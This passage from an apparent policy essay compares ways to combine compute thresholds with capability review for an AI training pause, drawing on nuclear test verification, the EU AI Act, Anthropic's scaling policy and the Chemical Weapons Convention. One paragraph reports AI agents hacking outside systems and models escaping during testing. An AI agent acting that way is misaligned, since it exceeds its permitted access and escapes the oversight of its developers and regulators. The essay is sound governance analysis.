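in which a and b depend on the rock. Americans knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs a good deal of the signal. The older, colder rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits it better. According to formulas that seismologists later fitted to the two sites, an explosion of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan. Anyone who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet explosion would put it at about 460 kilotons, three times the limit.

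American analysts knew about this difference and corrected for it, but disagreed about how large the correction should be. In 1986 the CIA changed its method and lowered its estimates of Soviet yields, but the Reagan administration continued to describe several Soviet tests as likely violations.

Random error added to the problem. The administration put the uncertainty of seismic estimates at about a factor of two, so a test of exactly 150 kilotons could register as anything from 75 to 300. About half of the tests a country conducts right at the limit will therefore appear to exceed it, and about a fifth will appear to exceed 200 kilotons. In *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the overall pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

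The negotiators had foreseen some of this. They agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. They also agreed to exchange geological data and the yields of selected past tests, which would have helped each side calibrate its formula. But the exchange was due only when the treaty was ratified, and the Reagan administration would not ratify it until it had better means of verification.

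On-site measurement ended the deadlock. American scientists had developed CORRTEX, a method that uses a cable lowered into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed of the crushing reveals the yield, to within about 30% according to the US government. In August and September 1988 the two countries held one test in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan, and each measured the other's test at the site. The results also gave the Americans a Soviet explosion of known size to check their seismic formula against. A new protocol in 1990 allowed on-site measurement of planned tests above 50 kilotons, and the treaty came into force that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test.

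Inspectors checking a compute limit could face much the same difficulty, since hardware records alone could lead them to overestimate a run by a factor of 2.5, as in the earlier example. The developer's logs would serve the same purpose as the cable in the hole. Parties to a treaty could avoid the mistake of 1974 by exchanging logs from a few completed runs when they sign, so that inspectors can calibrate their methods before anyone makes an accusation. More access would also help assessors agree on what a model can do, but it would help them less in deciding whether that is too dangerous, because how much danger is acceptable is not something they can measure.

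## Designs that combine a compute trigger with capability review

Compute limits and capability reviews tend to fail on different models. A compute limit misses a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay under it. Reviewers might recognise the danger, but they need a reason to look at that model and time to study it. Many designs therefore use both a compute limit and a capability review, and they differ most in what happens when the two give different results.

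Two hypothetical training runs illustrate the disagreements. One would use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model that reviewers think is harmless. The other would use 10^23 FLOP to distil a much stronger model into a dangerous one.

### Four ways to join a number to a judgment

The least restrictive design uses a compute threshold to trigger a review. A developer planning a training run above the threshold must submit the plan and may proceed unless reviewers find it dangerous. Heim recommends using compute as this kind of first filter, with evaluations to help determine which safeguards the developer needs.

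A rebuttable presumption shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A developer whose training run would exceed the compute threshold may not train unless it shows that the model would be safe. A simple trigger and a presumption give the same result in clear cases, but when the evidence is inconclusive, the developer may train only under the simple trigger.

A three-band design adds a second, higher compute threshold. Training runs below the lower threshold are unrestricted, those between the two are reviewed, and those above the higher one are forbidden, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Reviewers cannot approve runs in the top band. Drafters could let a large majority of an expert board approve exceptions, but the first exception would prompt many requests for others.

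In the fourth design, reviewers study what existing models can do and then raise or lower a fixed limit for everyone, rather than ruling on particular runs.

| Design | The large run that reviewers think harmless | The small run that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger opens a review | Goes ahead | Goes ahead without a review |
| Rebuttable presumption | Goes ahead if the developer proves its case | Goes ahead, unless officials have a separate power to stop it |
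| Three bands | Goes ahead in the middle band, stops in the top one | Goes ahead in the free band |
| Limit that reviewers adjust | Stops until they raise the limit | Goes ahead until they lower the limit |

The last column shows the weak point of all four designs. Each needs another way to bring small but dangerous runs to the reviewers' attention.

### How many dangerous runs each design stops

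Suppose developers plan 100 runs, of which 10 are dangerous. A compute trigger flags 90% of the dangerous runs and 30% of the safe ones, which is 9 dangerous and 27 safe runs. Reviewers who looked at every run would flag 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones, which is 8 dangerous and 9 safe runs. Suppose also that the errors are independent, meaning that reviewers are no more likely to misclassify a run that the trigger misclassified than any other run.

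If a run stops only when both the trigger and the reviewers flag it, the design stops

10 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 7.2 dangerous runs and 90 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 2.7 safe runs

If either flag is enough, it stops

10 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.2) = 9.8 dangerous runs and 90 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) = 33.3 safe runs

A trigger followed by review is the "both" design. It blocks very little harmless work, but it stops fewer dangerous runs than either the trigger or the reviewers would alone. Of the 10 dangerous runs, 2.8 get through, and one of those never reaches the reviewers because it doesn't set off the trigger. Better tests can't help with that run, so even perfect reviewers would stop only 9 of the 10.

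The presumption's results depend on how often reviewers are unsure. Suppose they clear 5% of the dangerous runs and 60% of the safe ones, and judge the rest either dangerous or inconclusive. Under the presumption, every run above the trigger stops unless reviewers clear it, so about 8.6 dangerous runs (9 × 0.95) and 10.8 safe ones (27 × 0.4) stop. For the three bands, suppose that 4 of the dangerous runs and 5 of the safe ones above the trigger are also above the higher limit.

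| Design | Dangerous runs stopped (of 10) | Safe runs stopped (of 90) | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone, as a ban | 9.0 | 27.0 | 0 |
| Review of every run | 8.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
| Trigger, then review | 7.2 | 2.7 | 36 |
| Presumption | 8.6 | 10.8 | 36 |
| Three bands | 8.0 | 7.2 | 27 |
| Either flag is enough | 9.8 | 33.3 | 64 |

Moving from a simple trigger to a presumption stops about 1.35 more dangerous runs and 8.1 more safe ones, or six more safe runs for each additional dangerous one. For a move from "both" to "either", the ratio is nearly twelve to one. People who want a pause generally believe that one dangerous run would do vastly more harm than a safe run does good. If they are right, both changes are worthwhile. The move to a presumption stops fewer additional safe runs per dangerous one, and it needs no more reviews than the simple trigger.

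Assuming that the trigger and the reviewers err independently is optimistic. A reviewer who rules before training has to forecast the model's abilities, often from its compute, so an unusually efficient method could cause both to miss a dangerous run. In the extreme case, the dangerous run that the trigger misses is one of the two that reviewers would also miss, and all 9 safe runs that reviewers would wrongly stop are among the 27 that the trigger flags. Requiring both flags then stops 8 dangerous and 9 safe runs, the same result as reviewing every run, but with 64 fewer reviews. Requiring either flag stops 9 dangerous and 27 safe runs, the same result as using the trigger alone, so adding reviewers does not help catch dangerous runs that the trigger misses.

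Reviewers can reduce the correlation by using evidence that doesn't depend on compute, such as tests of partly trained copies or records showing which stronger models supplied the training data. They also need a way to find dangerous runs below the trigger. If whistleblowers or outside experts alerted them to half of these runs, reviewers would stop another 0.4 on average, raising the total from 7.2 to 7.6. Random checks would help much less, since checking 10% of the runs below the trigger would give reviewers only a one-in-ten chance of picking the dangerous one.

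### The European Union's presumption

The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained above a compute threshold have high-impact capabilities, and it also lets regulators apply the same rules to models below the threshold based on their capabilities. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce risk and doesn't ban training, but its procedure for combining a compute trigger with capability review is the most detailed now in force.

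The duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law adds a compute threshold to this capability standard. The European Commission, the EU's executive, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to its *Article 51* (text current to 27 July 2026). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that the count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as pretraining.

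The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies budget their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pretraining run. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It must supply the evidence, which can include forecasts of benchmark scores. The Commission doesn't accept planned safeguards as grounds for exemption, because it treats them as a way to manage the risk rather than proof that there is none. The developer's duties still apply while the Commission considers the arguments.

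For a model below the threshold, the burden is on the Commission, which can designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's size, data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Six months after designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. This power could reach the small distilled model, but only if someone notices it, and much of the listed evidence, such as benchmark results and user numbers, exists only after training.

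The Commission first excludes many large but harmless models, because the duties cover only general-purpose models. It regards 10^23 FLOP of training compute, together with the ability to generate text, speech, images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The duties therefore don't apply to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to predict the weather, or to one that only transcribes speech. A pause could copy this exemption, as long as officials checked the training data instead of relying on the developer's description.

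The definition of high-impact capabilities would be dangerous to copy into a pause agreement because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. The threshold therefore rises as the frontier advances, and a developer just above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model is no longer among the leaders. This makes sense for reporting duties, because it concentrates them on the strongest models. In a pause, however, one secret violation, or one new model from a country outside the agreement, would raise the threshold and loosen the ban for everyone else. A pause needs a threshold set at a fixed level of danger, even if officials later revise it.

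#### How the EU has used these powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

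After OpenAI's agents hacked outside systems, a European Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall over specific incidents. By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them, since the Act mostly regulates companies that put models on the market. A pause would have to regulate training itself.

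These steps don't include designating a smaller model or ruling on a developer's rebuttal, so they don't show how strict the Commission would be in either case.

The 10^25 threshold has not changed, although Article 51 requires the Commission to update it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 tens of models were about to exceed the threshold and the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), adopted on 8 July, then amended the Act but kept the threshold at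 10^25.

This delay is tolerable for a reporting duty, since an outdated figure mostly produces unnecessary paperwork, but it is a poor sign for a pause. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation and must legally keep it current, yet it left a figure from 2023 in place for three years. The governments that pressed for a change also wanted a higher figure, while a pause would need a lower one.

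### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used a compute trigger that partly adjusted for better algorithms. The company had to test its models for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute rose fourfold, including during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

A new run with twice the compute and methods 2.5 times as efficient counts as a fivefold rise in effective compute, so it would pass the fourfold threshold and trigger tests. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a company that never enlarges its runs will still trigger tests about every nine months (ln 4 / ln 6 ≈ 0.77 years). If its runs also grow 4.5-fold a year, the interval falls to about five months.

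The policy had a sixfold buffer and the next tests were due at fourfold, which left a margin of 6 / 4 = 1.5, so training could continue between tests. This margin was thin because anyone who underestimated the efficiency gain by more than a factor of 1.5 could pass the danger point before the next test, and published estimates of the gain differ by much more than that.

In October 2024 Anthropic changed the trigger so that it would run its full assessment on models that were "notably more capable" than the last one tested. A model could qualify through a fourfold rise in effective compute in areas relevant to the risks, or through six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The interval was longer than before, to avoid rushed tests. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, so the policy could miss dangerous capabilities in such a model. The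 version adopted in February 2026 dropped the numerical trigger and relies mainly on risk reports, which Anthropic planned to publish every three to six months, with further analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable.

An outside regulator would have trouble using effective compute. Counting operations requires hardware records and logs, but the efficiency multiplier depends on a company's secret methods and on experiments that the company designs. A developer that wanted fewer reviews could estimate a smaller multiplier. A fixed interval, such as three months, is harder to dispute. A pause could require a review at a fixed amount of raw compute or on a fixed date, whichever came first.

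### Letting measured capability set the compute share

The AI Futures Project proposes reversing the usual order. Reviewers would first measure how capable the best models are, and officials would then use the result to adjust the minimum shares of compute that companies must devote to customers and to published safety research. Reviewers would use something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, perhaps with an emphasis on risky skills such as automating AI research. Auditors would need access to unreleased models, because a company's best model may be among them.

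A company only has to follow the current shares. Officials respond to a surprising test result by tightening the shares for the whole industry, not by outlawing the company's existing models. This protects companies from being singled out, but it also means that one company's dangerous advance slows all of them.

Even a small increase in the customer minimum would greatly reduce the compute left for capability research. Raising the minimum from 70% to 73%, with safety still at 25%, would cut that share from 5% to 2%. The proportional cut would be smaller in practice because safety work also teaches companies how to improve their models. The project assumed in its modelling that this spillover is worth another 5% of compute, in which case the effective total would fall from 10% to 7%. Raising the customer minimum to 75% would eliminate openly permitted capability research but leave the spillover.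 To slow progress further, officials would have to move compute from safety work to customers.

A government could start with the strictest limits. The project considers a complete pause the easiest option to impose without preparation, and would loosen it once auditors could check the shares. If the government started with looser limits, officials would have to recognise when to tighten them. The project is confident that strict limits make sense once a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. But it worries that AI might already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time people agreed it had reached this one.

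The main weakness of adjusting a limit by measured capability is that measurements describe only models that already exist, so the adjustment lags behind the danger. Frequent measurement shortens the lag, and drafters can shorten it further by having the limit drop automatically when a test result crosses a stated level. The remaining lag may be acceptable for a slowdown, but it probably isn't for a pause meant to prevent the first model of a certain kind, unless officials start with a limit strict enough to leave a wide margin.

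### A precedent from chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a broad standard with a list without the filter's blind spot. It bans toxic chemicals and their ingredients unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and their types and quantities fit that purpose. The ban therefore covers toxic chemicals that nobody has yet invented. A separate annex sorts known chemicals into three schedules, which determine what factories must declare and where inspectors go.

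| | Example | Main numerical limits |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | At most one tonne of all such chemicals per country |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Declare a plant above 1 tonne a year; inspections above 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | Declare a plant above 30 tonnes a year; inspections above 200 tonnes |

Using a chemical as a weapon is illegal even if it isn't on the list. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because water treatment and the plastics industry use large amounts of it. In 2023, investigators from the treaty's organisation concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018. Novichok nerve agents were also missing from the list when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. That use was already illegal,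 but factories had no specific duty to declare the chemicals. Governments added them to Schedule 1 in 2019.

A training pause could copy this structure by forbidding dangerously capable models of any size and requiring declarations and reviews above a compute trigger. A developer who knowingly built a dangerous model with 10^23 FLOP would then break the law, even though no inspection was due. Under the four designs above, that developer generally could not be punished until officials changed the threshold or used a special power. The general ban would also give developers less reason to plan runs just below the trigger, which would reduce the need for the anti-avoidance clauses discussed earlier.

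The broad ban would do less to find such runs. Declarations didn't reveal the Novichoks, and a legal duty below the trigger helps only if somebody reports a breach. The ban also brings back the problem of fair notice. Drafters could limit this problem by punishing only developers who knew of the danger or ignored clear signs of it.

A test based on purpose works less well for AI training than for chemical weapons. Making sarin in bulk for no medical or protective reason reveals the producer's intentions, but a company can build a dangerous model while sincerely trying to cure cancer. The standard for training therefore has to address the model's likely abilities and the developer's control over it, which are harder to establish. Sarin's effects are also known in advance, whereas a training run can produce abilities its developers did not expect.

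The Convention's list also goes out of date much more slowly than a compute trigger would. The addition of the Novichoks was the first change to the schedules in 22 years, and the chemicals already listed were as dangerous as ever. A compute trigger could be badly out of date after two years. The Convention has a useful procedure for technical changes. Once its executive council recommends a change, it takes effect unless a member country objects within 90 days. A treaty on training could use this procedure to lower its trigger, but it would need to limit objections, since under the Convention a single country can send the proposal to the full membership by objecting.

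### Costs, drift and pressure

Critics of hybrids object that governments must pay both to choose the number and to judge the cases. In Kaplow's cost model, with the invented figures used earlier, a hybrid costs 12 to write: 10 for the rule and 2 for the standard. Applying the number costs 1 in every case, and the 36% of cases that go on to review cost another 3 each, so the average is 1 + 0.36 × 3 = 2.08 per case. With 11 or more cases, the hybrid costs less in total than a pure standard, since 12 + 2.08 × 11 ≈ 34.9 and 2 + 3 × 11 = 35. It always costs more than the pure rule. Its supporters have to justify the extra cost by the harmless work it permits, which in the example is 24.3 of the 27 safe runs that a ban at the trigger would stop.

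A fixed compute trigger also misses more dangerous runs as training becomes more efficient. A hybrid handles this better than a ban because officials can set the trigger low and accept many false alarms. A safe run that crosses the trigger is usually only reviewed, whereas a ban would stop it. Suppose a lower trigger flags 99% of the dangerous runs and 60% of the safe ones. With the same review as before, the hybrid stops 7.9 dangerous runs and 5.4 safe ones, but the number of reviews rises from 36 to 64. In practice, then, how low officials can set the trigger depends on the regulator's staffing rather than on the harm to harmless developers. As efficiency improves, the regulator will run short of reviewers and will have to rush reviews or let some runs through unreviewed.

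Companies near the line will press the reviewers hardest, because a small change of opinion can decide their cases. A compute filter may even concentrate this pressure, because it selects the largest runs, which belong to the richest companies. Using three bands reduces what a company can gain by lobbying reviewers, because they have no power to approve a run above the upper limit. The company can lobby for a different limit instead, but that change would be public and would help its competitors too. Drafters can also keep the officials who set the limits separate from the reviewers and require written reasons for every approval. These measures don't make borderline judgments reliable, but a presumption against approval at least ensures that doubt doesn't favour the company.

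Developers will object most to the delay. At the price of $1.80 an hour used earlier, 10,000 idle H100s cost $432,000 a day, or about $26 million over a 60-day review. The loss would usually be smaller, because a company can use the chips to serve customers while it waits, and it can apply for review before reserving them. Some of the delay is also acceptable under a pause, which is meant to slow this work down. Delay would hurt a small developer with one project and a temporary cluster more than a large one, so reviewers should probably handle small and familiar runs first.

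### Whether training stops while a review is pending

The most important default in a pause is whether the developer may keep training until the reviewers decide. If training continues, the review may have no effect. At the useful rate assumed earlier, 10,000 chips finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, so a 60-day review would end about a month after the model was finished. The developer would also gain by answering questions slowly, and if the reviewers refused permission, officials would have to make the company destroy a finished model and confirm that no copies remained.

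Training should therefore stop, or not begin, until the reviewers approve it. A developer that waits unnecessarily loses time and some money, but can usually save a partly trained model and resume from it later. Continuing wrongly is a much worse mistake because it may produce a model that nobody can contain.

US drug law uses different defaults for different risks. A company may generally begin a clinical trial of a new drug 30 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. It may not sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes. The first default suits a small, closely watched experiment that doctors can halt. A frontier training run can resemble such an experiment at the start, but the developer can't take back what it produces.

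Stopping training by default gives officials a dangerous power, since they can ban a run by never deciding on it. A deadline helps only if the law specifies what happens when officials miss it. Automatic approval would reward companies for overloading reviewers with documents, and the hardest cases would be the most likely to pass without a decision. It would be safer to send overdue cases to a second panel, with training still stopped, and to make the first panel explain the delay publicly. Drafters could allow automatic approval for runs just above the compute trigger that use familiar methods, where a mistake is less likely to be serious.

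The Chemical Weapons Convention has a good model for resisting political obstruction. Any member can demand an inspection of another member's territory at short notice, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. A few governments friendly to the inspected country therefore can't block it by abstaining or stalling. No country has ever requested such an inspection, so the procedure is untested. A pause on AI training could apply the same idea to a run already under way. If inspectors reported danger, training would stop at once and resume only if a large majority of the supervising body voted to allow it.

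The text also has to define what counts as stopping. A developer that halts pretraining but continues reinforcement learning on the latest saved copy is still making the model more capable. One that uses the copy to generate training data for another model is transferring the copy's abilities to that model. While a review is pending, the developer should store the weights securely and not train the model further or use its outputs for training. Reviewers would need an exception for their own tests, including the brief fine-tuning used to reveal hidden abilities, and should delete the altered copies afterwards.
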